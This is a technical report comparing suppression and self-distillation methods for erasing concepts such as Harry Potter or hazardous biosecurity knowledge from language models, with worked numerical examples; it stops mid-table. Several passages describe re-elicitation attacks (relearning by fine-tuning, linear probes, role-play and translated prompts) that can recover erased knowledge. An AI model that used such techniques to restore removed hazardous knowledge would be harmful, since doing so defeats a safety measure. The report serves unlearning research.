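# Erasing concepts from AI models: suppression compared with self-distillation

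## What does it mean to erase a concept from a model?

Concept erasure means changing a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the model no longer produces or uses knowledge of a chosen concept. It is part of a wider field called machine unlearning. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces that name to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and the early motive to privacy law, above all the European "right to be forgotten". Developers have since wanted to remove other material besides personal records, including copyrighted novels, artistic styles, and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted material would work, but it costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper ways to change the existing one.

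This report compares two kinds of erasure methods. Suppression methods fine-tune the model (train it a little further) with a penalty on the concept itself, which lowers the concept's probability or disrupts its internal representation. Self-distillation methods build a modified version of the model that behaves as if it lacked the concept, then train the model to imitate that version.

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich set the task of making a language model forget the world of Harry Potter while keeping other fantasy novels and general English. According to *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), forgetting was tested with 300 prompts about the Harry Potter universe, and what remained was tested with common language-understanding datasets. The concept to erase is the whole fictional world, with its characters, spells, places and plots and the links between them. It doesn't include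 the name "Harry", which the model should still be able to use for other people.

Erasure methods usually use two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what to remove and a retain set with examples of what to keep. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept for the first and 300 from English Wikipedia at large for the second. Because 300 sentences cannot cover everything about a concept such as Hogwarts, a good method has to extend the erasure beyond the examples in the forget set.

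### Logits, KL divergence, teacher and student

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities using p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "Harry's closest friends are Ron and", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. "Hermione" has logit 6, "Sarah" 2 and "the" 1. Softmax gives "Hermione" about 98% of the probability. Lowering the logit for "Hermione" to 2 ties it with "Sarah" at 42% each and leaves 16% for "the". The probabilities of "Sarah" and "the" rise even though their logits stay the same, because probabilities must add up to one. Any method that lowers one token's probability therefore raises the probability of others, whether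 or not its designer chose which ones.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number. In the toy example, the divergence from the original distribution to the edited one is about 0.74, using natural logarithms.

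In distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies the distributions P, another (the student) supplies Q, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the divergence at every position in a large body of text. At each position, the student gets a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas ordinary training gives it only the token that came next. The text can come from a fixed collection or, in on-policy training, from the student itself as it trains. In self-distillation, the teacher is a modified version of the same model.

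### A concept or a set of documents

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove the seven novels from a model. Read strictly, this means removing the influence of those seven documents, so that the model ends up as though they had never been in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. If D is the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, the goal is A(D − S), the model that would result from training on everything else. Two training runs never end in exactly the same weights, so the formal definition compares probabilities. For any set of possible weights, the probability that the treated model's weights fall in that set must match the probability for a retrained model, up to a factor e^ε and a small allowance δ.

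A model that fully met this standard could still identify Hermione. Reviews, fan fiction, encyclopedia entries and newspaper articles all remain in D − S, and a network trained on them learns much of the story. The model would lose whatever came from the novels alone, such as long verbatim passages. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a model would have predicted the forget set just as well without training on it, unlearning should leave the model unchanged.

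The reference point for concept erasure is instead A(D − S_full), where S_full is all the training data that carries the concept. The developer provides only a sample S of this data, so removal must generalise from the sample to the rest, much as learning generalises from examples to new cases. The two goals are the same only when S contains all of S_full.

This second definition also has problems. Nobody can list S_full for a web-sized corpus, and some broad abilities (the paper's example is edge detection) have no natural subset of the data to leave out. Experimenters therefore tend to use a more modest standard. Suslik and colleagues count erasure as successful when accuracy on questions about the concept falls to chance level, performance elsewhere holds, and the change survives attempts to reverse it. This standard tests only behaviour, so the weights need not match those of any retrained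 model.

The right test depends on the goal. A membership inference attack is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, usually based on whether the model predicts that text unusually well. It suits the publisher's request, but it can mislead as a test of concept erasure, because a model might show no trace of the particular sentences in the forget set while retaining all the knowledge they contained.

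### Not saying and not knowing

A model can stop mentioning Hogwarts while its weights still encode the place. The clearest example is a model fine-tuned to reply "I do not know" to every question about the Harry Potter books. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from the network's internals from those that aim only to restrict its output. They suggest that a data protection law may require removal, while restricting output may be enough to filter harmful knowledge.

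Ren and colleagues label methods by their intended effect, which can be confusing. They classify training that lowers the probability of forget-set text as intended removal. Its mechanism is suppression, though, and only experiments can show whether it removes anything.

Researchers have several ways to test whether a concept has been erased. Suslik and colleagues ask each question in two formats, an open-ended one to test whether the model can produce the answer and a four-option one to test whether it can still recognise it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct option from the model's internal activations. In a relearning test, the tester briefly fine-tunes the treated model on related text and measures how fast the concept comes back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies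 Unlearning*, run such attacks at several learning rates (the size of each training step) and keep the most successful, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

Each of these tests shows only whether a particular attempt recovered the concept. If it fails, a cleverer or longer attempt might still succeed, so none of the tests directly shows that the model no longer knows the concept.

### Three measures and a standard

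Precision is how completely a method removes the target concept in all its forms while preserving closely related knowledge. If the target is Harry Potter, its forms include a question about the boy with the lightning scar that never names him, and the same question in French. The related knowledge includes other fantasy novels. It also includes subjects such as English boarding schools, where it is not obvious how much the model should forget.

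Retained capability is how well the model performs on everything unrelated to the erased concept, including writing fluent text. Researchers often measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and with ratings of conversation or instruction-following, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

The remaining measure is resistance to re-elicitation, or how hard it is to recover the concept by prompting, further training or some other change to the model. All three measures are needed together, because each is easy to satisfy alone. For example, a network that outputs only noise has lost the concept of Harry Potter along with everything else, and leaving a network untouched preserves all its capabilities.

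Researchers use an oracle model, trained from scratch without the target data, as the standard for true removal. Lee, Foote and colleagues define it as a model trained on the original model's pretraining data after perfect filtering of everything directly related to the unwanted capability. The oracle provides a baseline for relearning tests. Any model will learn about Harry Potter if trained on enough Harry Potter text, so researchers need to compare how fast the treated model learns it with how fast a model that never had that knowledge does. Training an oracle is usually too expensive for commercial-scale models, so experiments that include one tend to be small.

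### Four benchmarks

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoid the filtering problem by inventing the target. They used GPT-4 to make up 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and trained models on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors while keeping knowledge of the other invented authors, real authors and general world facts. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else in the training data, the question-answer pairs to be forgotten contain the entire concept, so removing them amounts to removing the concept.

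*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of news articles and of the Harry Potter books against six criteria: no verbatim recall, no answers to questions about the text, no sign that the text was in the training data, preserved utility, and stability under both large and repeated removal requests. The books task separates document removal from concept removal because its retain set is the Harry Potter fan wiki, so a model that lost all knowledge of the wizarding world would fail. A model that passes should be unable to report what Aunt Petunia tells her son about the frying pan but still able to explain the spell that opens things.

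RWKU comes closer to concept erasure. Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people and give the unlearning method only the target's name and the original model, with no forget or retain text. They test the result with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, including role play, other languages and hints. They also check neighbouring facts. For example, once Stephen King has been erased, the model should be unable to answer who wrote *The Shining* but still able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

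The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* tests for hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions stand in for more dangerous information. After erasure, a model should fail them but remain fluent and keep its scores on MMLU. Li and colleagues do not allow the erasure method to train on the questions, so it has to generalise from related papers and documents.

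Researchers still use TOFU and WMDP. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP with domain papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

"Failing" means different things on different benchmarks. A WMDP question has four options, and the evaluation takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The target is this chance level. A score far below it would be a warning, since a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if something in it still distinguishes that answer. An oracle will not always score exactly 25%, because general knowledge sometimes rules out an option.

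Open-ended answers have no such floor. MUSE and RWKU score them by word overlap with a reference answer, and overlap can be low because the model lacks the fact, refuses to answer, or produces gibberish. Maini and colleagues instead divide the average probability of several false answers to each forget-set question by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, adjusting for length. They then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios with that of a model retrained without data on the forgotten authors. The aim is for the test to find no difference, so training that makes the true answers far too improbable also fails.

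### The two axes of the comparison

Erasure methods differ in their training signal and their starting weights. The signal either pushes the model away from the concept or trains it to imitate a modified version of itself. If training starts from a copy of the original network, the new model inherits whatever encoded the concept. It inherits only part of the original if some of the weights are overwritten first, and nothing if training starts from random weights.

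| | Original weights | Damaged or fresh weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Push away from the concept** | Suppression methods: lower the concept's probability or disrupt its representation | Nearly empty: a fresh network has no concept to push away from |
| **Imitate a modified self** | Self-distillation in its usual form: the student starts as the original model and learns from an edited or specially instructed copy | Distillation into a new network, or into a partly overwritten copy (noised distillation) |

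Prompts and filters that hide a concept without changing any weights fall outside the table, although a prompted model can serve as a teacher.

Some methods combine elements of suppression and distillation. Many suppression methods add a KL term that trains the model to imitate its original outputs on the retain set. In one version of the method that Li and colleagues propose, the penalty on hazardous text is also a kind of imitation, because it trains the model to match the original model's internal activations, shifted in the direction that separates a "novice" prompt from an "expert" one. Noised distillation uses a model that a suppression method has already treated as its teacher.

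## How do methods that train against a concept work?

Suppression methods usually minimise a sum of two losses, L = L_forget + λ·L_retain. The forget loss falls as the concept becomes less available on text from the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model does well, or behaves as it did before, on text from the retain set. λ sets the balance between the two losses. Each training step draws a few examples from both sets, computes the gradient of L (the direction of weight change that raises L fastest) and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. The methods below share this loop and differ mainly in the forget loss. All but one date from before 2025, but researchers still compare new methods with them in 2026.

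### Gradient ascent

Ordinary language-model training minimises −log p(y|x), where x is the text so far and y is the text that follows. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set, so its loss is L_GA = log p(y|x). *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original training lowered −log p(y|x) on the forget set, so raising it again should roughly undo that training and approach a model that never saw the text.

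Suppose a forget-set sentence begins "At the end of August, Harry packed his trunk for" and continues with "Hogwarts". The model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.70, "Eton" 0.15, "the" 0.10 and all other tokens together 0.05. By the softmax formula, the derivative of log p("Hogwarts") is 1 − p with respect to that token's own logit, and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other logit. A gradient-ascent step therefore lowers the logit of "Hogwarts" in proportion to 0.30 and raises the logits of "Eton" and "the" in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10.

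The table below shows the results of repeating this step with a step size of 1, treating the other tokens as a single token and letting each logit move freely.

| Steps taken | "Hogwarts" | "Eton" | "the" | Others | Next push on "Hogwarts" | Loss, log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.39 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.71 | −1.22 |
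| 5 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.96 | −3.24 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.02 | −1.00 | −6.41 |

In ordinary training, the push on the correct token is +(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push fades as p approaches 1, so training settles down. Reversing the sign makes the push grow as p approaches 0. The loss also falls by about 2.3 for every tenfold drop in p, with no lower limit, so the optimiser keeps pushing "Hogwarts" down even after the model has effectively stopped producing it.

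Zhang and colleagues blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model soon writes gibberish. For logistic regression, a much simpler model than a transformer, they prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of gradient-ascent steps, assuming the forget examples overlap little with one another. They also ran gradient ascent on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with two authors to forget. Forget quality, the benchmark's statistical comparison with a retrained model, peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. They found that the best time to stop varied from case to case without a discernible pattern.

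In the example, the lost probability goes mostly to "Eton". It begins as the second most likely token, so its logit rises the most, and it ends with 88% of the probability. The model also becomes more certain. Entropy, −Σ p·log p, measures how spread out a distribution is, and it falls from 0.91 to 0.42 over the seven steps. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the same point more generally: reversing the loss suppresses the target token without guaranteeing higher entropy. In a real network the logits depend on shared weights, so it is harder to predict which token will gain probability.

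### Gradient difference and the retain term

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, which gives the loss L = log p(forget text) − λ·log p(retain text). Suppose the retain set contains "In 1440 Henry VI founded Eton", and the model gives "Eton" a probability of 0.40 at that position. The retain term raises the logit of "Eton" in proportion to λ × 0.60, while the forget term lowers the logit of "Hogwarts" in a forget-set sentence. The retain term cannot go below zero, but the forget term can fall without limit, so their sum still has no lower bound.

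*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a second common retain loss, a KL term that keeps the model's outputs on retain text close to those of the original model. At the first step the two models are identical, so the term is zero and has no effect on the weights. It starts to affect them only after the forget loss has changed the model. Ordinary training on retain text affects the weights from the first step, and it can also improve the model's knowledge of the retain set.

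The retain and forget halves of the loss change the same weights, and their gradients can point in opposing directions. Ren and colleagues describe one remedy from Bu and colleagues that rescales the two gradients to equal length before combining them. If g_r and g_f are the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss on retain and forget text, the combined direction is g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖. A small step against that direction lowers the loss on retain text and raises it on forget text, and neither gradient can dominate by being larger.

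The retain term directly protects only the sentences it samples, however it is combined with the forget loss. It compares the model's output with a desired output on those sentences and contributes no gradient for anything else. Other knowledge survives if it relies on the same parts of the model as those sentences, or if the forget loss happens not to disturb it.

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects each forget update into the null space of the retain set's features. If x is the input that a layer receives on retain text, W is the layer's weights and ΔW is the update, the projection aims for x·ΔW = 0. Then x·(W + ΔW) = x·W, so the layer's output on that text does not change. This guarantee covers only the inputs used to compute the null space and their linear combinations. The output can still change for an input with a component outside their span. *KUDA* also relaxes the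 constraint, because target knowledge and retained knowledge overlap.

Training on a retain set close to the concept can restore the concept, so a larger or closer retain set doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues collected subject-specific retain sets for biology and cybersecurity but did not train on them. Their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, which was different enough from the forget set not to restore what training had removed. However, general text contains few sentences about the concept's close neighbours.

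The retain term's weight, λ, affects both utility and forgetting. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5 while using their own method to forget 20 of TOFU's authors. Increasing the weight improved utility throughout, but it improved forget quality only up to about 2, after which forget quality fell. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence structure and answer templates while the forget term removes specific facts, and that this brings the model closer to a retrained one, which would also write fluent answers with the wrong details.

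### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to give the forget loss a floor. They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred answer and treated each forget-set text as a rejected one. The result is

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

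where p is the current model's probability for the text, p_ref is the original model's probability for the same text, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As p shrinks towards zero, so does the loss, and it cannot go lower.

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

In the running example, p_ref is 0.70. At the first step p equals p_ref, so W is 1 and the step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to 0.67 when the probability of "Hogwarts" reaches 0.35. At 0.07, a tenth of the starting probability, W is 2 × 0.07 / 0.77, or about 0.18. At 0.007 it is about 0.02. The push on the logit is W multiplied by 1 − p. It is 0.30 at the first step, then 0.43, 0.17 and 0.02 at the three lower probabilities. Under gradient ascent, the push at p = 0.007 would be 0.99.

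With a smaller β, NPO reduces an example's weight less as its probability falls. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89 after a tenfold drop in probability, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. In their logistic-regression setting, the model's distance from its original weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it still drifts without limit, but exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent. They think some drift is probably unavoidable because the purpose is to undo earlier training.

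NPO also doesn't specify what should replace the forgotten text. Yuan and colleagues print an answer from a model that had undergone NPO with a retain term on TOFU. Asked for the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956, the model gave the name Fatima Al-Sabah instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The fluent but false reply fits the conjecture about templates, but the name itself came from whatever remained in the network after unlearning.

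### SimNPO

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes NPO for using the original model as its reference. Every forget example starts with a weight of 1, whether the model has memorized the text or barely knows it. NPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent during the first pass through the data, which risks damaging the model's utility. Later, it keeps widening the gap between the trained model and the original, even on texts that the original hardly knew.

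Removing p_ref from the formula for W would not help, since the weight would become constant and the method would again be gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead changed the quantity that the loss measures. Their method, SimNPO, uses the average log-probability per token:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log p − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The margin γ makes the requirement stricter, and Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero. With γ = 0 the loss equals (2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/|y|)), which again has a floor at zero. The weight on the gradient is

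W′ = (1/|y|) · 2p^(β/|y|) / (1 + p^(β/|y|))

With β = 1, the weight W′ is 0.82 for the single token "Hogwarts", which the model gives a probability of 0.70, and 0.10 for another forget-set token with a probability of 0.05. NPO would give both tokens a weight of 1 at the start of training. SimNPO therefore trains hardest against the text the model knows best, and dividing by |y| keeps long answers from dominating the updates.

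Fan and colleagues split a TOFU forget set of ten authors by answer length. NPO's forget quality, where 1 is best, was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences that move among ten states, with two groups of sequences to forget. In one version, they left one of these groups out of the original training, so the model had barely learned it. When both methods reduced performance on the retained sequences equally, NPO produced a larger gap between the two groups than SimNPO did. The artificial test isolates the mechanism well, but the TOFU split is weaker evidence that the reference model causes the uneven forgetting, because the TOFU answers differ in more than length.

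### Representation misdirection

The losses so far act on output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, acts on the activations inside the network. In the form that Fang and colleagues give, the loss is

L_RMU = E_forget ‖a(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖²

where a(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer, a₀(x) is the original model's vector for the same text, u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the target lies. Each E is an average over the set that it names. On forget text, training moves the activations towards c·u. On retain text, it holds them where they were.

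A two-dimensional example shows one step of training on RMU's forget loss. Let the activation after "Harry packed his trunk for" be (3, 1), let u be (0.6, 0.8) and let c be 10, so that the target is (6, 8). The squared distance is 3² + 7² = 58. A gradient step on the activation with step size 0.1 covers a fifth of the gap and leads to (3.6, 2.4), at a squared distance of about 37. The next step is smaller because the gap is smaller, and the gradient is zero at the target. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the argument about runaway gradients does not apply to it.

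If training succeeded completely, every forget-set text would produce the same vector at that layer, so the later layers could not use it to distinguish a sentence about Hogwarts from one about Quidditch. The model would have to continue the text from a meaningless vector that its later layers never received in training. The loss does not specify what the model should output, and the resulting text is often incoherent.

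Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer ℓ and update only layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. This saves memory and allowed them to apply the method to models of up to 34 billion parameters. Every other layer keeps its original weights, which is relevant when someone tries to bring the concept back. To erase two subjects, they alternate between updates on biosecurity text and updates on cybersecurity text.

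An early version of the method, called CUT, took its direction from the "novice" and "expert" prompts described earlier instead of using a random one. Li and colleagues considered this more precise than a generic direction, but later papers describe and test the random form. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random form on similar grounds, arguing that a random shift does not depend on which features of the activation carry the concept, so it also disturbs knowledge encoded in overlapping parts of the same space.

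### CRISP

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tries to select those features before suppressing anything. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable theme. The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original vector and penalises total feature activity, so most features are inactive on any given token.

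CRISP runs forget and retain text through the model and records which features activate. It ranks the features by how many more forget tokens than retain tokens activate them, and selects the top k. Of these, it keeps only the features whose total activation on forget text, divided by their total activation on retain text, exceeds a threshold.

Suppose one feature fires on 900 tokens of Harry Potter text and 30 tokens of other fantasy, with total activations of 1,800 and 40. The difference in counts is 870, and the ratio of total activations is 45. A second feature, which responds to schools in general, fires on 700 and 400 tokens, with totals of 900 and 600. Its count difference of 300 might put it in the top k, but its ratio is only 1.5. With a ratio threshold of 3, CRISP would suppress only the first feature.

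Fine-tuning then minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The forget loss averages the activation of the selected features over forget tokens, with a smaller term for the average activity of all features. The retain loss keeps the model's activations on retain text close to their original values. The coherence loss does the same at the final layer for 20 generated sentences about each domain, to keep the model fluent on subjects near the target. Ashuach and colleagues train only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the weights that remains in the model. Earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders mostly switched features off while the model was running, so anyone with a copy of the weights could undo the change.

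Feature activations in these autoencoders cannot go below zero, so CRISP's forget loss also has a minimum. Once a selected feature's activation reaches zero on a token, it no longer contributes to the loss. But CRISP depends on the autoencoder. Ashuach and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B because public autoencoders exist for both. The forget loss does not cover any part of the concept that the autoencoder misses or spreads over features that fall below the threshold.

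CRISP also uses different retain data from Li and colleagues. For biosecurity, its forget set contains abstracts on expert-level virology and its retain set contains abstracts on general biology, so the retain term directly covers topics close to the one being erased. In principle, CRISP has less need of a distant retain set because it suppresses selected features, and the selection step has already excluded those that the two sets share.

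### Maximum entropy, a borderline case

Another way to remove "Hogwarts" is to make every token equally likely. Maximum-entropy training does this by maximising the entropy of the model's predictions at each position of the forget text. This is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the uniform one, which gives each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary probability 1/|V|.

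In the four-token example, the target probability is 0.25 for each token. The first step lowers the logit of "Hogwarts" in proportion to 0.39 and raises those of "Eton", "the" and the others in proportion to 0.15, 0.14 and 0.10. Gradient ascent started with similar changes, but here they shrink to zero as the probabilities approach 0.25. "Eton" cannot become dominant, because the loss would lower its logit once its probability rose above 0.25.

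Yuan and colleagues proposed this objective in 2024 because they doubted the usual goal of imitating a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Nobody can predict how such a model would answer questions about people absent from its training data. They tested TOFU's stand-in for one, a model fine-tuned without the 20 authors to be forgotten, and GPT-4o classed 74% of its answers about those authors as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. A person who asks for their data to be erased may not want the model to invent facts about them instead. The uniform target, by contrast, is well defined and does not depend on the data.

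The uniform distribution is also a target that no real language model would produce. After "packed his trunk for", a model that had never been trained on Harry Potter would still give substantial probability to "the", "a" or the name of a place, and almost none to a closing bracket. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the uniform distribution gives each of these 0.001%. Training towards it removes grammar at those positions along with the concept, and the retain term has to confine the damage to forget text. *Distinguishable Deletion*, an ICML 2026 paper, accepts this consequence. It treats output that resembles random sampling from the vocabulary as the proper sign of an "unknown" state, and uses a quantity called free energy to measure how close the model is to that state.

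*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* levels only the K highest logits at each position. It argues that levelling the whole vocabulary takes too much computation and that the leading candidates determine what the model writes. Levelling "Hogwarts", "Eton" and "the" while leaving the closing bracket improbable would preserve some grammar, but the tied candidates would still be ones that the original model ranked highly partly because it had learned from the novels.

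Researchers classify maximum entropy differently. Lee and colleagues use it as their example of matching an output distribution, as opposed to manipulating gradients or representations. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between methods that diverge from the original model and methods that converge on a chosen target, and they put maximum entropy in the second group. For this report, it fits better with suppression than with self-distillation. It resembles distillation in form, with the uniform distribution as teacher, but that distribution is not a version of the model and contains no information about how to write a sentence.

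### Which of these methods are still in use

None of the older methods has dropped out of the literature. In the table below, "floor" refers to the forget loss alone.

| Method | Introduced | Floor | Work from 2026 that tests or reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2022 | None | Fang and colleagues |
| Gradient difference | 2022 | None | Zare Zade and colleagues |
| NPO | 2024 | Zero | Zare Zade and colleagues |
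| SimNPO | 2024 | Zero | *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) |
| RMU | 2024 | Zero | Suslik and colleagues |
| Maximum entropy | 2024 | Zero | Zare Zade and colleagues |
| CRISP | 2025 | Zero | Suslik and colleagues |

The name SimNPO can refer to different set-ups. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* describes it as a method without an explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues combine it with one. A poor score for SimNPO without a retain objective would therefore be weak evidence about Fan and colleagues' original method.

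The objection that the loss is unbounded is valid for gradient ascent and gradient difference, but not for the other five suppression methods, whose losses have a lower bound. A more common weakness is that the methods do not specify a usable replacement output. NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the forget text without specifying what should replace it, and RMU and CRISP disrupt activations without specifying what the model should then write. Maximum entropy specifies an output, but it is not usable.

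## How does a model learn from an edited version of itself?

In self-distillation, the edited teacher gives the student a target probability for every token. These targets determine, before training starts, what the student should write in place of the erased text. In every method below, the student starts from the original model's weights. The methods differ mainly in how they edit the teacher.

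### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, asked what a model that had never read the books would predict at each token. They rejected gradient ascent because most tokens in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising that word weakens the model's understanding of "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" would only make "Hermione" the most likely next word.

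They had no model that had never read the books, but they could easily make one that had read them more. They trained Llama-2-7B further on the novels and on about a million tokens of synthetic discussion of them. This "reinforced" model brings up the books even without a cue, completing "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. A token whose logit rose during the extra training probably belongs to the concept, so the target lowers it:

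z_target = z_original − α · max(0, z_reinforced − z_original)

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. In the running example, the model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.70, "Eton" 0.15, "the" 0.10 and all other tokens combined 0.05. Suppose the extra training raises only the logit of "Hogwarts", by 0.6. The formula then subtracts 5 × 0.6 = 3 from that logit, and "Eton" becomes the most likely token.

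This correction fails in two situations. When the original model already gives "Ron" a probability close to 1, further training barely raises its logit, so there is little to subtract. The reinforced model may also predict the scene more accurately and rank "Hermione" first where the original ranked "Ron" first. The formula then lowers the logit for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the top prediction.

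Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second way of finding the target. They had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic replacement for each, producing a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its predictions as targets for the unaltered text. After "Harry Potter studies", the student learns to predict what the original model would predict about someone with an ordinary name. The aim is to break the link between Harry Potter and magic while leaving the name usable.

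Replacing names can teach the model inconsistencies. For example, training on the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would teach it that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To prevent this, the researchers excluded each name from the loss after its first appearance in a passage, and they lowered the logits of replacements for names that had already appeared.

The full method applies the reinforced model's correction to the predictions on translated text, then keeps only the highest-scoring token at each position as a label. The original model then trains on these labels for about 150 steps. This took roughly one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's original training.

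Keeping only one token as the target discards most of the teacher's distribution. In the example, "Eton" would get a target probability of 1, although the adjusted logits give it only 0.45. The published probabilities are consistent with this. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero over 120 training steps, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Later methods train on the whole distribution, or at least on its most likely tokens.

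Eldan and Russinovich also tested the reinforced model and the dictionary separately. Using only the reinforced model had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". Using only the dictionary could match the full method's forgetting, but it lowered scores on general benchmarks more. When they used both, the resulting model completed a sentence about Harry's best friends with "Sarah and Emily". However, it still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and supplied "Mudblood" as the insult for wizards with non-magical parents.

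They released the model and invited others to look for more leaks. One response was *The Boy Who Survived: Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported* (2024). In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) found that the treated model could still recognise details of the story, though it had mostly stopped generating them. It answered 58.6% of four-option questions about the books correctly, compared with 66.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

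### UNDIAL

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, do without the reinforced model and the dictionary. They point out that an auxiliary model trained on the forget set contains exactly the material to be removed, which is dangerous if it leaks. Their teacher is the original model with a constant γ subtracted from one logit, that of the token x_t that actually comes next in the forget text:

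z_teacher = z_original − γ · e(x_t)

Here e(x_t) is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The student trains on the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and its own, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution. That entropy is constant because the teacher never changes, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

With γ = 3, the weight of "Hogwarts" in the softmax shrinks by a factor of e³, or about 20, from 0.70 to 0.035. Dividing each weight by the new total of 0.335 gives targets of about 0.10 for "Hogwarts", 0.45 for "Eton", 0.30 for "the" and 0.15 for the others.

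If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for that token is q − p. A training step therefore changes each logit in proportion to p − q. At the start, p − q is 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60 for "Hogwarts" and +0.30, +0.20 and +0.10 for the other tokens. The table shows the results of repeating this step under the same assumptions as the earlier table for gradient ascent.

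| Steps taken | "Hogwarts" | "Eton" | "the" | Others | Next push on "Hogwarts" | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.40 | 0.37 |
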